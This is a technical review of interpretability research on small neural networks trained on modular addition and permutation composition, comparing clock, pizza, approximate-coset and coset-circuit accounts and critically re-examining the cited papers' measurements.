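Yip and colleagues found an equally awkward case when they fitted both formulas to the logits of their main network, which had constant attention and four key frequencies. The pizza formula gave an R² of 0.86 and the clock formula gave 0.98. By this test, the network looks more like a clock, even though its architecture makes it average its inputs.

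The explanation is the doubled frequency. Each neuron mainly responds to one frequency k but also, more weakly, to 2k. That weaker response adds a multiple of −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the logits, the same correction that an accompanying pizza makes. We can check that this is enough. If the correction has a coefficient of 0.37, the total factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.37 cos w(a − b).

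This factor stays between roughly 0.4 and 0.7, whereas the original ranges from almost 0 to 1. With a factor that varies so little, the clock formula would have an R² of about 0.985 and the pizza formula about 0.86, close to the measured values. When Yip and colleagues isolated the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the ranking reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula.

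In 151 networks that differed only in their seed, about 84 per cent of neurons had a second-strongest frequency that was double their main one. These runs used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues' (0.01 compared with 2), which may be why the correction survived here but not in Model A.

The corrected factor still depends only on a − b, so an ideal network of this kind would have a distance irrelevance of 0. One network can thus count as a clock by the fit of its logits and as a pizza by both of Zhong and colleagues' scores. Distance irrelevance measures whether the right-answer logits vary with the distance between the inputs, but not by how much.

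### The case for a single solution

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the division into clocks and pizzas. They compared four one-hidden-layer architectures with p = 59: Zhong and colleagues' transformers with constant and with learned attention, a network that adds the two embeddings, and one that concatenates them. According to the appendices, they trained 703 networks of each kind, though the main text can be read as giving 703 in total.

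Their argument starts from what each neuron receives before the ReLU. They assume that it is a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b with the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R).

McCracken and colleagues tested this description across depths, moduli and training settings, and it fitted the first layer well in every architecture. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons of every layer with such waves and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, because waves in a + b began to appear in later layers.

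If the description holds, the phases determine the geometry. When φ_L = φ_R in every neuron of a frequency's group, expanding the cosines shows that the group depends on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and over all input pairs they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the group depends on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The input pairs then lie on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, because each input has its own circle.

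A clock's output, (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), cannot arise in this way, because it cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice", so they treat it as an idealisation rather than an exception that some networks learn. In their results, only the architecture that concatenates the embeddings differs from the others, and it produces a torus.

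They also examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock. In each network, they took the group of neurons for one frequency and found that two dimensions contained more than 99 per cent of the variance before the ReLU, and that the points formed a disc. This is strong evidence because it does not depend on the new group's training settings. The result also limits how much a neuron's phases can differ. If they differ by 2δ, the share of the neuron's variance outside the disc is sin²δ, so a share below 1 per cent means a typical difference of less than about 12 degrees, or two steps on a circle of 59. In the concatenating network, four dimensions each had about a quarter of the variance, as the torus requires.

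### Torus distance

To compare many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded, for each neuron, the input pair (a, b) that activates it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, its two waves peak at the same number, so the pair lies on the line a = b. The torus distance is the number of steps from the recorded pair to that line on a grid whose opposite edges join. For p = 59 and steps along rows and columns, it is the smaller of |a − b| and 59 − |a − b|, so it ranges from 0 to 29. A variant uses the centre of the neuron's activity instead of its peak.

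The networks that add embeddings lay exactly on the line. Both transformers stayed close to it, with slightly more spread for learned attention, while the concatenating networks were scattered widely. The team measured the difference between architectures by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' scores for their own networks, averaging gradient symmetricity over all 59³ triples instead of 100:

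| Comparison | Torus distance | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Addition and constant attention | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Addition and learned attention | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Constant attention and concatenation | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Learned attention and concatenation | 0.57 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Addition and concatenation | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

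The two transformers are the closest pair on every measure. Networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention overlapped on both older scores, so neither score is always enough to identify the architecture. The networks with learned attention differed only in their seeds, but their scores ranged widely between the extremes of the addition and concatenation networks.

The table does not fully support the paper's claim that addition and the two kinds of attention are nearly the same. The two transformers are 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, a very strong difference on the paper's own scale. Plain addition is also far from either transformer on both older scores, from which the paper concludes in an appendix that the transformers do not simply add vectors. One possible reason is that a transformer's skip connection gives the embedding of b a second route to the neurons,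 so even constant attention does not treat the inputs quite equally.

Torus distance could miss such differences because it records only one location per neuron. A neuron that mixes a simple pair of waves with a small wave in a + b may still peak near a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention have this mixture, and describe attention as a weak non-linearity. Their two transformers also differed in learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

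### Comparing the shapes of whole layers

For deeper networks, the team compared the shape that each frequency's neurons trace out, layer by layer. They treated the activity of the group on one input pair as a point in space. All 59 × 59 pairs together give a cloud of 3,481 points, whose underlying shape they call a manifold. Topology describes such shapes by their holes, which the Betti numbers count:

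| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle or annulus (a flat ring) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A finite set of points has no holes of its own, so the team used persistent homology, which works like growing a ball around every point. As the balls merge, loops and voids appear and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones mostly result from how the points happen to be spaced.

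They applied the method to 100 seeds for each architecture at depths of one to three layers. In the first layer, addition and both kinds of attention mostly gave discs, and concatenation gave a torus. In later layers, the addition and attention networks gave discs or circles, while the concatenating networks changed directly from a torus to a circle. The logits approximated a circle in all four architectures. Some logits registered as discs, but in every case they checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

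The pizza formula shows why this would happen. For one frequency, its logits place each input pair at the angle w(a + b) and at a distance from the centre proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With p = 59, the smallest distance is about 2.7 per cent of the largest, so the points form an annulus with a tiny hole. A clock's logits differ only in that every pair is the same distance from the centre, so the points lie on a circle. An annulus and a circle have the same Betti numbers, so even a perfect topological analysis cannot distinguish the two formulas.

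The concatenating network comes closest to a true circle. Neurons that square their input again show why. If every neuron has φ_L = φ_R, the terms that survive the sum over neurons are proportional to

[1 + cos w(a − b)] · cos w(a + b − c),

which weakens for distant inputs as a pizza does. If the two phases are independent and evenly spread, the term with cos w(a − b) cancels, and what remains is the clock's logit, cos w(a + b − c). A network can therefore produce a clock's logits without attention, simply by giving its inputs separate phases.

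### Is the difference one of method or of degree?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four architectures approximate the same map from a torus to a circle. In coordinates, the map takes (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb) to (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), which is the clock's formula. They therefore keep the clock as a description of what the whole network computes but reject it as a description of the first layer. In a shorter abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the same group states that both transformers have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits.

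Earlier evidence fits this view. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the neurons, not the attention heads, formed the products for three of the five key frequencies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the clock's multiplication inside the model, and reports the same difficulty with large language models. The clock formula can explain 98 per cent of the logit variance in a network that averages, so the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported does not rule out averaging.

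But the group has to count a disc and a torus as the same to say that all the networks share one class of solution. They justify this by noting that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, made by adding the two circles' coordinates. That projection discards information. Pairs of nearly opposite inputs stay well separated from other pairs on the torus but crowd together at the centre of the disc, where the network has to use other frequencies or a correction term to recover the answer. This is a difference in computation, and it also shows in the logits. McCracken and colleagues, who unify both kinds of network as using approximate cosets, likewise treat it as an implementation detail.

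Researchers have not settled on the view that networks learn a single algorithm for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the clock and the pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard modular-addition transformer as a clock.

The measurements fit a continuous range better than two separate methods. Plain addition, with equal phases and logits that depend strongly on distance, is at one end, and concatenation is at the other. Standard transformers with different seeds fall at many points in between, so two of them can share key frequencies and still combine the inputs differently, although nobody has yet shown that either is a pure clock.

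## Do different frequencies mean different algorithms?

Suppose a network adds a and b mod 7 using frequency 1. If we double both inputs and take the network's logit for 2c as the logit for c, the result is cos(2π(2a + 2b − 2c)/7), which is the logit of a network that uses frequency 2. The answers stay correct because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so the two networks do the same calculation on differently named numbers.

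For any prime modulus p, multiplying the inputs and outputs by a fixed non-zero number m turns frequency k into mk (mod p). At p = 113, for example, m = 59 turns frequency 14 into 35, because 59 × 14 = 826, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 113. For any two frequencies, some m turns one into the other, so two networks that each use a single frequency differ only in how their inputs and outputs are labelled.

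### Sets of frequencies

With several frequencies, a single relabelling has to change all of them at once. There are 56 different relabellings at p = 113, since m and −m have the same effect on frequencies. Each nontrivial relabelling moves the frequencies in cycles of equal length, and that length is a divisor of 56 greater than 1. Five is not a multiple of any such divisor, so no nontrivial relabelling leaves a set of five frequencies unchanged. The 3,819,816 possible sets of five therefore fall into 68,211 classes of 56, and no relabelling can turn a set in one class into a set in another.

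Three of the five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with different seeds had four key frequencies each. Trying all 56 relabellings shows that these three sets belong to three different classes. The set from seed 4, for instance, includes 32, 17 and 51. Tripling 32 gives 96, which counts as 17, and tripling 17 gives 51. Neither of the other two sets contains a frequency and its triple, and relabelling cannot create such a pair.

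These relationships affect how well a network can separate the right answer from the others. Suppose the logits are an ideal sum of waves with equal heights that add up to 1. For p = 113, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one is:

| Frequencies | Lead |
|---|---|
| Any single frequency | 0.0015 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.017 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 (Nanda's main run) | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 1.01 |

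The second and third rows both have five frequencies, but one lead is about 28 times the other. The frequencies 1 to 5 all give neighbouring numbers similar scores, while different frequencies in the main run score different wrong answers close to the right one. He and colleagues found a similar effect in 128-neuron networks they built by formula for p = 23. Across all sets of four frequencies, the loss averaged 0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.016, more than half the average. For single frequencies, which are all equivalent, the standard deviation was only about 1 per cent of the average.

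When the modulus n is composite, relabelling can't turn every frequency into every other, because m must have no common factor with n. Relabelling therefore preserves the greatest common divisor of the frequency k and n. For n = 66, this divides the 33 frequencies into seven groups. Frequency 11 is alone in its group. Its wave repeats every six numbers, so it gives 0, 6, 12 and so on the same value. Frequency 1 gives every number a different position on the circle, so no relabelling can turn one of these frequencies into the other.

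### From exact to approximate cosets

In their May 2025 paper, McCracken and colleagues relabel each neuron separately, according to its own frequency, rather than relabelling the whole network at once. They argue that all the neurons then look alike.

For a frequency f with no factor in common with n, they define the step size d as the inverse of f, the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Moving from x to x + d advances the neuron's wave by 1/n of a turn. If we list the numbers in the order 0, d, 2d, 3d and so on, the wave therefore rises and falls just once, like a wave of frequency 1. (If f and n share a factor, they divide both by it first.)

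An approximate coset is a run of neighbours in this order:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

We can see how it generalises an exact coset by comparing frequency 11 at n = 66 and n = 67. At 66, the wave has exactly the same value at numbers six apart, and a neuron that receives this wave as input is active on three complete cosets of 11 numbers each. At 67, the values at numbers six apart are only nearly the same. If the wave is 1 at one number, it is 0.996 six numbers later. The neuron is active on 33 numbers in both cases, but at 67 they form one run of gradually changing values instead of three exact cosets.

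The paper calls a neuron "simple" if it has the wave pattern found in trained networks, with input waves that peak at s_A and s_B and output weights that peak at s_A + s_B. The neuron responds most strongly when a and b are within a few steps of their peaks, and it raises the logits of answers within a few steps of the sum of those peaks.

### One cluster at work

Model A, the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues classified as a pizza, adds numbers mod 59. One of its clusters (groups of neurons with the same frequency) has frequency 15. The step size is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59. McCracken and colleagues confirm that neurons in this cluster that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers four above and four below it.

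For the sum 20 + 28 = 48, an idealised neuron in this cluster with both input peaks at 24 is almost fully active, because each input is one step from the peak and each wave is at 0.994 of its maximum. The neuron's output weights peak at 48 and are almost as large at 44 and 52. Other neurons in the cluster have different peaks, but together the neurons produce a wave in the logits with its maximum at 48. If that wave has height 1 at 48, its height is 0.994 at 44 and 52, and 0.977 at 40 and 56. The cluster therefore narrows the answer down to an approximate coset around 48, but 48 leads 44 and 52 by less than 0.006.

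A hypothetical second cluster with frequency 2 has a step size of 30, because 2 × 30 = 60. Its five best candidates are 48, then 18 and 19, then 47 and 49. The five best for frequency 15 are 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56, so only 48 is on both lists. Adding the two clusters' logits gives 48 a score of 2 and the best wrong answers, 17 and 20, a score of 1.68 each, so the lead grows from 0.006 to 0.32.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

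The Chinese Remainder Theorem describes the exact version of this procedure. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, and the two cosets have one element in common. The exact version only works when the modulus splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 91 does.

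McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version that needs no such factors. The network has clusters at several frequencies, each of which picks out an approximate coset containing the answer, and summing the logits identifies the candidate that all the cosets share. They call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and regard it as one abstract algorithm that all the networks use, with different frequencies corresponding to different choices of cosets.

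Unlike the relabelling in the first part of this section, remapping every neuron by its own frequency ignores how the frequencies in a network relate to each other, so all 68,211 classes become the same. The method can show that two networks have the same kind of parts, but not that those parts fit together equally well.

The paper does have something to say about whole sets. It models the frequencies as m random choices and estimates how many a network needs for the right answer to lead every other by at least δm, with probability ρ:

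m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this reduces to m > ln n, or about 4.7 frequencies for n = 113. Requiring 90 per cent certainty instead of 50 raises the number to 6.3, so the formula is more useful for predicting how the number of frequencies grows with n than for predicting the number itself. The derivation also replaces each cosine with a parabola, which exaggerates the right answer's lead over distant candidates, so the result is an estimate, not a guarantee.

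The team's experiment on this growth rate covered moduli from 3 to 4,999 for networks without attention and up to 4,013 for transformers. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus, but the training settings also changed. For the networks without attention, the team reduced weight decay from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest and always set the width to eight times the modulus. The experiment therefore shows that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of the modulus.

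### Tests across seeds, depths and architectures

The strongest evidence for simple neurons is that networks keep working when fitted waves replace their neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten kept perfect accuracy after the replacement. Many combinations succeeded, at depths of one to four layers. In a separate test with 500 networks for each architecture and width, single waves fitted the first layer better as its width increased from 512 to 16,384 neurons.

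About a quarter of the team's runs at n = 91 contained neurons that were not simple. These "fine-tuning" neurons combine several multiples of one frequency. In the network the team examined most closely, deleting a cluster of four such neurons made little difference to accuracy.

Part of the evidence that clocks and pizzas both fit is a direct comparison of three neurons, one from each of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks and one from a network without attention. After the team remapped the neurons, their curves looked the same. But each curve shows the response to a while b is fixed at 5, and clocks and pizzas differ in how their logits depend on the distance between a and b. The comparison therefore shows that the neurons have similar inputs, but it doesn't show that the networks combine those inputs identically.

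The same analysis does remove one apparent difference between seeds. Zhong and colleagues had set aside many networks because plots of their embeddings showed looping curves instead of circles. In one network with n = 91, the first two principal components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle when plotted together. The third had frequency 8, and plotting it against the first produced a looping curve. The odd shape came from plotting two different frequencies against each other, so it does not indicate a different algorithm.

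The team counted which frequencies networks used over 100,000 seeds at n = 89 and n = 91. All frequencies were about equally common at both moduli, which the team took as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. The result for 89 is weak evidence, because relabelling makes all frequencies equally likely when the modulus is prime. At 91, relabelling cannot turn multiples of 7 or 13 into other frequencies, so the equal counts there were not guaranteed. The pattern did not hold at n = 66, where frequencies that give exact cosets were more common in every architecture.

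The counts also show that a network's frequencies are not independent of one another. At n = 91, a network that used frequency 2 was less likely to use its half, 1, or its double, 4. Relabelling preserves the relationship between a frequency and its double, so training favours some classes of sets over others. None of the five sets from Nanda and colleagues' runs at p = 113 contains a frequency and its double. This is consistent with the pattern at n = 91, but random selection would produce the same result about a third of the time.

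### Does the variation disappear in larger networks?

If different seeds just select different frequencies from the same list, a large enough network might learn every frequency on the list. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a 1,024-neuron network trained on addition mod 15 learned all seven frequencies, with an average of about 146 neurons for each. The paper also proves that, for commutative groups, a neuron with random starting weights is equally likely to learn any of the non-trivial irreps.

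He and colleagues give equations for the competition between frequencies within each neuron. Write α and β for the sizes of one frequency's wave in the neuron's input and output weights, and D for the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A larger wave grows faster and closes its phase gap faster. Each frequency in each neuron follows these equations independently, so one with a small initial advantage ends up much larger than the others. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase gap dominates with high probability. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

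Different seeds assign different frequencies to a given neuron, but with enough neurons every frequency appears many times. The phases also spread evenly around the circle, and the logits then take the same form whatever the seed. In a network with a squaring activation and shared input weights, each frequency contributes

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c) = ½cos w(a + b − c) + ¼cos w(2a − c) + ¼cos w(2b − c),

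where w = 2πk/p. Summed over all frequencies, the first term gives a peak at the right answer, and the other two give peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 mod 7, the main peak is at 1 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 3. This is useful evidence, because a lookup table also contains every frequency equally but has no reason to favour 2a or 2b. Two wide networks with these extra peaks would have more in common than a full set of frequencies.

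But size alone can't explain the variation in the networks that started the debate. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512 neurons. If each neuron had settled independently on one of 56 frequencies, the chance of any frequency being absent would have been about 0.5%, yet the main run used only five. On the same assumption, the 128 neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' networks would have covered about 50 frequencies at p = 113, but those networks had only 10 to 15 key frequencies.

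McCracken and colleagues traced this difference to the architecture. Networks with a single hidden layer learned all the frequencies when each input symbol had its own weight into each neuron. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a few, even with 1,024 neurons per layer. In another experiment at n = 91, the number of frequencies stayed within the logarithmic range as the width rose from 128 to about 8,200 neurons. Deeper networks learned even fewer frequencies but had lower losses and larger margins.

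They do not know why this happens. Nanda's embedding had 128 dimensions and 56 frequencies need only 112, so lack of room is not the reason in that case. The cause may be that all the neurons share one embedding. When a wave grows in the embedding, every neuron can use it, which could give the first few frequencies an advantage throughout the network. The equations above leave out any such effect because they treat each neuron separately.

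Weight decay can also reduce the number of frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* adds it to similar equations and finds that a wave must start growing rapidly before a deadline, which comes earlier as weight decay increases. Most neurons in the paper's experiments missed this deadline and shrank towards zero, while a few grew and became dominated by one frequency. With fewer surviving neurons, a network samples fewer frequencies, and the sets from different seeds can differ again. The effect of width therefore depends on how many neurons survive training, not just on how many the network starts with.

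### What margin maximisation predicts

Another approach is to work out which solution is best, regardless of the path of training. McCracken and colleagues report that Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that a one-hidden-layer network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency. The proof relies on a non-standard penalty on the weights, according to He and colleagues.

Using every frequency equally makes the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer as large as possible. Suppose the heights of all the waves add up to 1. The right answer's lead, averaged over every wrong answer, is then p/(p − 1), or 1.009 at p = 113, however the height is divided among the frequencies. The smallest lead cannot exceed this average, and it equals the average only if all the leads are the same, which requires equal height at all 56 frequencies. Five frequencies can give the same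 average lead, but the lead over some wrong answers will be much smaller than over others.

In experiments by He and colleagues at p = 23, where the neurons' scale was fixed, the average loss using 128 neurons fell from 1.64 for one frequency to 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11.

However, He and colleagues show that early in training, when the weights are small, reducing the loss is equivalent to increasing the average margin rather than the smallest lead. The average margin is the right answer's logit minus the average of all the logits. For a fixed total height, it is the same for one frequency as for 56, so early training does not favor a varied set, and any variety has to come from the starting weights. A varied set becomes an advantage later, when the closest wrong answers dominate the loss.

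Margin maximisation thus predicts that every frequency survives, and so does the lottery account if enough neurons grow. Neither explains why a transformer ends up with only five. The formula based on random frequencies shows that about five can be enough, but not why training produces so few when 56 would give twice the lead for the same total height.

### How much does the shared algorithm explain?

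The obvious objection to the approximate Chinese Remainder account is that a description broad enough to cover every seed may reveal little about any one network. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, so even the whole set of numbers qualifies. McCracken and colleagues prove that all simple neurons in the first layer are active on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem. They say the proof is short because the definition is powerful, and that this is why most of the paper tests whether trained neurons are in fact sinusoidal.

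The account rules out a network that stores each answer separately, and it would be doubtful if replacing neurons with waves usually destroyed accuracy. But it does not predict much of what distinguishes one network from another, including which frequencies a seed will produce, how well they will work together, and whether the logits weaken when the inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle, as they do in the pizza algorithm.

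McCracken and colleagues argue that the earlier disagreements arose because researchers compared networks at different levels of abstraction without saying so. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a circuit does at one frequency or irrep, not the strategy of the entire network. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical implementation of that method.

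This is a reasonable defence of studying more than one level, but it makes it harder to call the shared solution an algorithm. The paper places that solution at Marr's first level, which concerns the problem and not the method, so two networks could share it and still use different algorithms. But the template also specifies part of a method, namely periodic neurons and a sum over several frequencies, so it seems to belong somewhere between the first two levels.

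The paper also makes a testable conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. The team tested only cyclic groups, relied on Stander and colleagues' finding of exact cosets for permutation groups, and left the many other groups for later work.

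## How did a second analysis of the permutation networks find a different algorithm?

Like Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues first observed that the networks' weights concentrate on a few irreps. But they reached a different conclusion after plotting the raw inputs to individual neurons, before the ReLU and without converting them to irreps. One neuron's inputs took only six values, one for each coset in S_5 of a subgroup called F_20. F_20 contains the 20 permutations of the numbers 0 to 4 that have the form x → ux + v (mod 5), with u non-zero.

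Almost all the other neurons followed the same pattern, each with some subgroup. To test how general this was, the team trained 128 networks on S_5, with 128 hidden neurons each, and 100 networks on S_6, with 256 each. They concluded that the networks use what they call coset circuits to work out which cosets contain the answer, and do not multiply the matrices of irreps.

### The sign neuron and the (H_1, H_5) neuron

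The simplest coset circuit uses the subgroup of even permutations, A_5, and its only other coset, the odd permutations. A typical sign neuron is one half of the two-neuron sign circuit that Wu and colleagues also found. It fires only when a is even and b is odd. If it fires, the product is odd, but if it doesn't, there is still a one-in-three chance that the product is odd. Every network had at least two sign neurons.

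This circuit is simple because the cosets of A_5 that contain a and b determine the coset that contains ab. Apart from the trivial subgroup and S_5 itself, no other subgroup of S_5 has this property. For the subgroups without it, the networks use two related subgroups at once, one for each input. For example, the subgroup H_i consists of the 24 permutations that leave object i in place i. The permutations that put object 5 in place 1 form both a right coset of H_1 and a left coset of H_5, and a neuron can use this shared coset to test the product.

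Stander and colleagues give the following example of an (H_1, H_5) neuron:

| Place k | Left input if a moves the contents of place k to the first place | Right input if b puts object 5 in place k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

In the product ab, b puts object 5 in some place, and a then moves the contents of one place to the first place. Object 5 ends up first exactly when these two places are the same, which is also exactly when the inputs cancel.

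There are 25 equally likely combinations of places. The inputs add up to zero in five of them, to a positive number in ten and to a negative number in ten. Because of the ReLU, the neuron fires only in the ten positive cases, and whenever it does, object 5 is not in the first place. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires in the ten negative cases. The two outputs add up to twice the distance between the two places, so both are zero only when the product passes the test.

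### Twenty-five tests for one permutation

There is one such test for each pairing of object and place, or 25 in all. If ab puts the objects in the order 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, the five tests for "object 3 in place 1", "object 5 in place 2" and so on are inactive, and the other 20 are active. No other permutation gives the same pattern. The output weights can then lower a candidate's logit whenever a test is active for an object in the place where that candidate puts it.

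We can check that this solves the whole task. Write g(x) for the place to which permutation g moves object x, and suppose that all 25 tests use a pair of neurons with the values in the table. The logits are then

logit(c) = −2 Σₓ |b(x) − a⁻¹c(x)|,

where the sum runs over the five objects. The right answer gets 0 because a⁻¹c equals b when c = ab. Every other candidate gets −4 or less. Fifty neurons are therefore enough to answer all 14,400 questions, which fits comfortably in a hidden layer of 128. By comparison, the exact matrix-multiplying construction of Marchetti and colleagues, which uses a different activation function, needs 768 neurons for a four-dimensional irrep.

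The same method works with other subgroups. There are six subgroups in the F_20 family (F_20 and its conjugates, which we get by relabelling the five objects), so they give 36 tests. Networks that relied mainly on one subgroup generally used the H_i family, but many networks mixed several subgroups, some with only one or two neurons. The mixture varied between seeds, so describing the networks by cosets instead of irreps does not make their features universal.

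S_6 has an additional source of variation, a second family of six subgroups that have the same structure as S_5 but do not fix any object. A relabelling of the 720 permutations that preserves their multiplication table exchanges this family with the ordinary one. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer either family, just as there is no reason to prefer any frequency when the modulus is prime.

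### Measuring coset concentration

To find the subgroup that best fits a neuron, Stander and colleagues define a score for a list f of one number per permutation and a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset) / Var(f),

where the sum runs over the cosets of H. The score is 0 if f is constant on every coset. S_5 has 156 subgroups and S_6 has 1,455, so they could try all of them for every neuron and keep the lowest score.

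The formula adds up the variances instead of averaging them, so its scale depends on the number of cosets. If H has m cosets, the score is m times the share of the variance that lies within cosets. The next table shows what this means for S_5:

| Subgroup | Number of cosets | Typical score of a random list | Variance within cosets at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_5 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| H_1 | 5 | 4.8 | 20% |
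| F_20 | 6 | 5.7 | 17% |
| Any subgroup of two elements | 60 | 30 | 1.7% |
| Trivial subgroup | 120 | 0 | Always 0% |

The trivial subgroup, in the last row, gives every list a perfect score of 0 because each of its cosets contains one permutation and so has no variance. A literal search over all 156 subgroups would therefore always select it. The whole group scores exactly 1 for every list, so no neuron could have a lowest score above 1. The paper does not mention excluding either subgroup or correcting for the number of cosets. Its reported scores are not all zero, so the trivial subgroup was evidently not included in the search, possibly because many programs treat the variance of a single number as undefined.

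Adding the variances makes the test stricter for small subgroups. This is a reasonable safeguard because dividing a list into more pieces tends to reduce the variance within them. But it also means the paper is wrong to interpret a score of 1 or more as no reduction in variance. For example, the F_20 neuron scored 2.96 at 100,000 training steps, which means that about half of its variance already lay between the six cosets. By 130,000 steps, its score was below 0.00001.

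Over 99.2 per cent of the neurons in the 228 networks scored below 1. Random lists would hardly ever score that low, but a neuron that uses one irrep might. Such a neuron's list may have the form wᵀρ(g)v for two vectors w and v. If ρ is the standard irrep and v points in a random direction, the neuron has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 1 for each of the ten subgroups generated by a single swap, so it would usually score below 1 for at least one of them. The figure of 99.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that v points in a special direction.

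The very low scores are much better evidence. In the median S_5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 10⁻⁵ and 86 scored below 10⁻⁷. A random v would score below 10⁻⁵ for one of the swap subgroups less than one per cent of the time. For a score this low, the subgroup must leave v almost exactly fixed, and the irrep account gives no reason to expect that.

### Removing neurons by score

The team then deleted the neurons that scored 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks, and it fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. If fewer than 0.8 per cent of neurons score that high, though, the deletion removes only about one neuron per network on average, and a network with 128 neurons could probably lose most single neurons without making mistakes.

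Stricter thresholds test the claim better:

| Neurons deleted | Number deleted in the median network | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10⁻⁵ or more | 24 of 128 | At least three quarters of networks stay at 100% |
| Score of 10⁻⁷ or more | 42 of 128 | The median stays at 100%, but many networks collapse |

At least half the networks can therefore do without roughly a third of their neurons, as long as they keep the ones that match cosets most closely. Other networks collapse at the stricter threshold, but this isn't evidence against coset circuits. A score of 10⁻⁶ is already an almost perfect match, so the stricter threshold also removes working coset neurons. The experiment shows that coset neurons are enough to perform the task in most networks. But a neuron can match cosets and also lie in one irrep's subspace, so the deletions don't show how the network combines these neurons.

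### The earlier evidence reconsidered

Stander and colleagues go through the four kinds of evidence that Chughtai and colleagues gave for the representation algorithm. They argue that two fit coset circuits equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the other two.

The first is the correlation between logits and characters, which a coset circuit produces by counting. Suppose each of the 25 tests outputs exactly 0 if the product passes and 1 if it fails. The logit for c is then minus the number of objects that c and ab put in different places. If they agree on n objects, the logit is n − 5. The permutation abc⁻¹ then leaves n objects in place, so its standard character is n − 1. The logit is therefore the standard character minus 4, and its correlation with the character is exactly 1, even though the network only checks where objects go.

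Stander and colleagues prove more generally that if membership in the cosets of a set of conjugate subgroups involves only one non-trivial irrep, the count of shared cosets is a weighted sum of that irrep's matrix entries. How closely the count follows the irrep's character depends on the weights.

The fit to characters ranged from 39 to 85 per cent among the S_5 networks in the earlier comparison of seven groups, possibly because real neurons are not perfect switches. In the 50-neuron circuit above, the penalty for a wrong place grows with its distance from the right one, and the standard character explains only about 53 per cent of the logit variance, even though the circuit's output is always correct. Adding neurons with other values for the five cosets would even out the penalties and bring the figure closer to 100 per cent.

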